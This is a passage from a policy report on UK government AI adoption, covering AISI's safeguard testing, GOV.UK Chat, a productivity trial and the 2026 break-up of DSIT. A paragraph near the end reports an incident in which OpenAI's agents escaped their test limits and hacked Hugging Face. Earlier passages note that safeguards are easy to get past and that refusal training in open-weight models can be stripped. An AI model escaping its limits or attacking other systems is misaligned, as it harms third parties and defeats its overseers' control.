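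A model with strong protection against biological misuse may be weak against other kinds, because some developers build defences only in that area. AISI often found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past. A buyer for a public service should ask the supplier about safeguards against fraud and abuse, which the service is far more likely to face than questions about pathogens.

A more capable model is also not necessarily safer. In AISI's data, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The developer's effort on defences mattered most. GDS designed Chat so that it could upgrade to new models, and this evidence suggests GDS should repeat its security tests after each upgrade.

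Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need particular care. They may be trained to refuse some requests, but users can easily remove that training, and the developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. A department that runs such a model on its own servers can control who uses it, but must provide the monitoring that a commercial host might have supplied.

AISI does not name the models in these comparisons, so a department cannot use them to choose between suppliers. GDS's Playbook does not provide this information either. AISI could give departments the names privately, but its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists only policy, national security and work with developers as the government's uses for the findings, not purchasing.

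The results are also becoming dated, since they cover models only up to October 2025. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of posts included no second edition as of 26 October 2026.

### Training, software and research

Wallich told GovInsider that he and a colleague at AISI had developed training in the basics of what frontier models can do, which had reached more than 400 civil servants and was in high demand. The interview does not cover which departments they came from or whether they bought or ran AI differently afterwards. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had also held exercises and briefings across government that year to prepare teams for new AI capabilities.

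AISI's testing software, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use since May 2024. A team supplies a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers, and can have one model grade another's. GDS tests Chat in much the same way, so Inspect would suit the job. GDS does not mention Inspect in its accounts of this testing, though its engineers may use it. When the government launched the software, it said AISI, i.AI and Number 10 would work together on further open-source safety tools, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Beaumont wrote that governments around the world use AISI's tools, but named none.

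In February 2026 AISI published a productivity study with the government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a randomised trial with 500 people recruited online, half of the comparison being those with access to a leading language model from early 2025 and the other half those without. The four tasks represented activities common to many jobs:

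| Task | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | Quality up 22%; no clear effect on speed |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | Quality up 23%; no clear effect on speed |
| Organising and prioritising work | No clear effect |
| Interpreting information for others | Time down 42%; no clear effect on quality |

Across all four, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. Those figures imply that they took about a fifth less time, but that difference was not statistically significant. AISI calls the results preliminary because the sample was small.

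A department considering AI assistants can learn more from the differences between tasks than from the average. The study gives some support for using AI to explain information and none for using it to set priorities, which is a large part of many policy jobs. But the participants were not recruited from the civil service, and they worked on short, artificial tasks with a model that is now well out of date.

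### How regular the cooperation is

According to GDS, AISI helped with Chat at several points over about 18 months, from advice before the website pilot to checks before the public release. All the detail comes from GDS. AISI's list of posts includes none about testing Chat or any other government service, and GDS has not published how many attacks AISI tried or what weaknesses it found.

This silence is weak evidence that AISI did little else, since it may have tested other departments' tools or advised them on suppliers without announcing it. Until the Trends Report, AISI had "primarily shared" its results "within government channels and with AI companies", according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. There is also a good reason not to publish the weaknesses of a live public service.

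AISI readily announces its partnerships. It has posted about agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Australian AI Safety Institute, and about joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, but not about any standing arrangement with GDS. While both bodies were part of DSIT, they hardly needed a formal agreement, so the lack of one then means little. A written agreement would be more useful now that they are in different departments, but neither has announced one.

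## Who answers for AI adoption, and what the end of DSIT changed

The lead on bringing AI into the public sector moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024 and back to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. GDS moved to DSIT in 2024 but did not return to the Cabinet Office in 2026. Each department still answers for the AI systems it runs, but there is a dispute over who answers for the progress of government as a whole.

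### Split ownership, and DSIT's attempt to end it

In March 2024 the National Audit Office's (NAO's) *Use of artificial intelligence in government* found that the Cabinet Office and DSIT shared responsibility for AI adoption, and that a draft strategy did not yet make clear who would be responsible for carrying it out. Of the 87 public bodies the NAO surveyed, 37% already used AI and 70% were piloting or planning it.

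The July 2024 transfer put both halves of the job in DSIT. Peter Kyle defended it to peers that November, in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). He said he had created the "digital centre of government" with the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster (the senior minister in the Cabinet Office) and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. He said DSIT would hold the expertise in data, digital services and AI, and would work with other departments to improve their dealings with the public. He later told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that no other department had been allowed to make such significant changes, and that the prime minister had accepted that DSIT's aims required them.

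The argument was that DSIT had no general power to instruct other departments, so GDS could push reforms through from DSIT only while the prime minister, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury supported it.

The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine whether public spending gives value for money, took evidence on the government's use of AI in January 2025. Its March report, *Use of AI in Government*, questioned whether DSIT had enough authority over other departments and concluded that DSIT would need support from the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. The committee also reported that an estimated 28% of central government systems were "legacy" technology, which is old and hard to maintain or to connect to newer systems.

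DSIT was still working through the recommendations more than a year later. Emran Mian, its permanent secretary, wrote to the committee in May 2026 to extend some deadlines, according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). He reported progress on buying AI, since one government purchasing system now gave access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms. But DSIT had improved that system with the Government Commercial Agency, which belonged to the Cabinet Office.

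The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher in June. *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the government had a vision for digital government but no detailed, measurable plan to deliver it. Ministers could not hold anyone to account for the results because the data on digital spending was poor. The committee also dismissed the £45 billion savings estimate as hype that damaged the government's credibility.

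The MPs said that delays caused by the 2024 move, along with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the January 2025 blueprint (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). They believed that the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre, but thought it unrealistic to reverse the change in this parliament. They asked ministers to give GDS clear political and technical leadership where it was. Seven weeks later, a new prime minister moved GDS, but not to the Cabinet Office.

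### The July 2026 break-up

Andy Burnham announced the end of DSIT on 20 July 2026, in one of his first acts as prime minister. Unnamed sources told City AM that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office (*‘Phenomenal waste of time’*). Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) noted that the first announcement left the future of GDS in doubt. The fact sheet of 22 July confirmed that GDS would go to DCMS.

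Parliament waited seven weeks for a fuller breakdown. In early August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the three receiving departments because press reports about where DSIT's teams would go remained "unconfirmed" (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). Ministers replied on 8 September. The table combines the fact sheet with that reply, as reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

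| Work | Home since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDS and digital government | DCMS |
| Cyber security, digital skills, telecoms and online safety | DCMS |
| Overall AI strategy | Cabinet Office, through the new AI Taskforce |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office, through the AI Taskforce |
| AISI | Cabinet Office |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |
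| Science, research and innovation | BIST |
| AI Economics Institute | Shared by the prime minister's office and the Treasury |

Some official documents place AISI and the Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Burnham created this office in July to combine 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, so the two descriptions are compatible.

Even the September letter left a "small number of policy areas" unassigned, and some staff did not yet know where they would work. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) adds that some corporate functions were also unresolved, and that ministers expected to settle everything by the end of September.

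### The AI Taskforce

The Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and leads on AI adoption across the public sector. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out who is in charge:

- Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and later a science minister in DSIT, is the chair. He reports directly to the prime minister.
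- Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet. He is also a minister in BIST.
- The Taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, who is the country's most senior civil servant.
- It is based with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Oliver Ilott, a founding director of AISI and DSIT's last director general for AI, runs the AI Taskforce day to day. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment on 10 August.

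The new Taskforce is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which the Cabinet Office presents as proof of what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can do. The comparison is only partly convincing. The Vaccine Taskforce had to secure a specific product, and the government could count the doses, whereas AI adoption depends on hundreds of public bodies changing their systems and ways of working. The announcement includes no budget or target for the new Taskforce.

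Its accountability is also less simple than the slogan, because the chair answers to one person and the organisation to two others. In *Rewiring the state and the future civil service*, a lecture on 10 November, Romeo (2026) explained the Carltona principle, which applies in such cases. Named after a 1943 court case, it means that the law treats officials' decisions as those of their minister. Narayan is therefore the person who must defend the Taskforce's decisions in Parliament, whatever Vallance advises the prime minister in private.

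AISI is well represented in the new arrangement, which includes Jade Leung as well as Ilott. Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser in the autumn, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and gave up both full-time roles at the end of September. The government had promised in the fact sheet that a prime ministerial adviser would support the Taskforce, but on 23 September it said only that it would appoint a new one "in due course". Neither of the Cabinet Office's announcements mentions a comparable post for GDS.

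### Two claims on the same work

Under the July fact sheet, the Cabinet Office is responsible for AI adoption and DCMS is to "continue to drive the modernisation of government and public services via the GDS". These responsibilities overlap, since modernising a public service now often means putting AI into it.

Most of the practical means for AI adoption went to DCMS. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* cites an internal document, which DSIT confirmed to the magazine, that listed GDS, its product teams and its digital transformation group among the transfers. GDS still maintains the Playbook and the ATRS. The fact sheet does not mention i.AI. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, treats i.AI as part of GDS and so outside both of the AI minister's departments.

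The fact sheet does not assign AI assurance to either BIST or the Taskforce. BIST is the natural choice because the unit that held it dealt with the wider economy, but the Taskforce could also claim it as part of AI strategy.

The extent of the Cabinet Office's remit is also unclear. The UK government's fact sheet gives it the lead on AI "across the Civil Service" in one sentence and on "public sector AI adoption" in the next. The difference is large because the NHS, schools, police forces and councils are in the public sector but mostly outside the civil service. Romeo has direct influence only over the civil service. Her published objectives, widened in early November, cover AI adoption there, according to *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* (Hill, 2026). A council that wants help with AI could reasonably turn to either GDS, which already planned to support local government,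 or the Taskforce.

Suppose a department wants to launch a chatbot quickly, but GDS, which has standards to defend, thinks the testing is inadequate. The Taskforce has a reason to favour speed. Before July 2026, one secretary of state could have settled the matter. Now Narayan would have to agree it with Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, or with the DCMS minister Ian Murray. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* says Murray's brief includes digital transformation. If the ministers could not agree, Haigh or Burnham would have to decide.

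Scrutiny by MPs has also become more scattered. Onwurah's committee was to become the Science and Technology Committee because it had no department left to scrutinise, and its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). A new committee would cover BIST. GDS would normally come under the DCMS committee, and AISI and the Taskforce under the one that covers the Cabinet Office.

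Onwurah's committee had been able to question one department about all of them. In early September, shortly before the change, it wrote to Narayan about an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient and raised a conflict of interest at ARIA, a research funding agency that went to BIST. Narayan's double post meant one minister could answer on both issues, but it does not help with GDS, which is in neither of his departments.

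### The arguments, and the record

Ministers said the new structure was needed because the task was urgent. Angela Smith, who answered for the government in the Lords, said the scale of advances in AI called for "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". The Cabinet Office said the Taskforce puts AI at the centre of government "for the first time", and Narayan added that AI now had a place at the Cabinet table.

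Neither the Cabinet Office's role in AI adoption nor AI's representation in Cabinet is entirely new. The Cabinet Office housed i.AI until July 2024 and led on public-sector adoption when the auditors found the ownership unclear. DSIT's secretary of state was a full member of the Cabinet. The difference is that AI now has a minister at Cabinet with few other responsibilities, while digital government depends on a secretary of state who is also responsible for museums, gambling, football and the BBC.

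There is some evidence for leading from the centre of government. GDS launched GOV.UK from the Cabinet Office, and the science committee, which had studied the DSIT arrangement closely, thought the digital centre belonged there. The government also appointed the Taskforce's chair within four days and its director general within three weeks, whereas DSIT let the post of government chief digital officer lapse in 2025.

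But GDS also struggled to carry out digital transformation when it was in the Cabinet Office, as Dunlop points out, and the failed attempts to hire a government-wide digital chief date from those years. Being in the Cabinet Office did not give GDS control over other departments' budgets or old systems, and it will not give the Taskforce that control either. The checks on digital spending are the nearest thing to that control, and they belonged to GDS when DSIT closed.

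The government's case is weakest on urgency, at least in the short run. The MPs' finding that the 2024 transfer delayed delivery is the best available evidence of how reorganisations affect this work. One peer warned during the July exchanges that "12 months is an eternity in AI". The new minister and his director general had both worked on AI in DSIT, which should shorten the disruption for AI policy, but GDS has to settle into a new department for the second time in two years.

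Dunlop says restructuring departments could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, once lost productivity is counted along with new IT and aligning salaries. That figure comes from the institute's earlier work on such changes and is not an estimate for DSIT. Her objection about lost focus also deserves somewhat less weight. DSIT had a single brief for technology, but it also had a run of interim leaders and struggled to win other departments' cooperation, according to Computer Weekly, and after two years its digital programme still lacked a delivery plan. Dunlop accepts that the department had teething problems, but she argues that it had just got through them and that Burnham should have given it more backing instead of starting again.

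The most serious objection is that AI is now separate from digital and data. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) argued that this separation would make good decisions harder in an already complicated field. The Public Accounts Committee's findings on legacy systems explain why. A department that keeps its records in a 30-year-old database cannot do much with an AI model until the database is replaced or connected to the model. The central teams for data standards, shared platforms and cyber security are now in DCMS. The Taskforce can press a department to adopt AI, but it has to ask GDS for help with the data and system problems that usually prevent adoption.

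DSIT's AI group and GDS had separate chains of command, so the department's defenders can overstate how well it joined up their work. The colleagues who worked together on GOV.UK Chat can continue to do so across departments if their ministers want it.

The change may also affect regulation. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, welcomed Narayan's promotion but told Computer Weekly that moving AI responsibilities to the business department could disrupt work on regulation and governance. Her concern applies to only part of the brief, because overall strategy went to the Cabinet Office. But BIST's main interest in AI is growth, and existing regulators will now deal with two departments that make AI policy. Dunlop, who calls the break-up a mistake, accepts that it is done and asks Burnham to insist on clearer responsibilities. For adoption, that would mean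 a published agreement on which decisions the Taskforce makes and which GDS makes.
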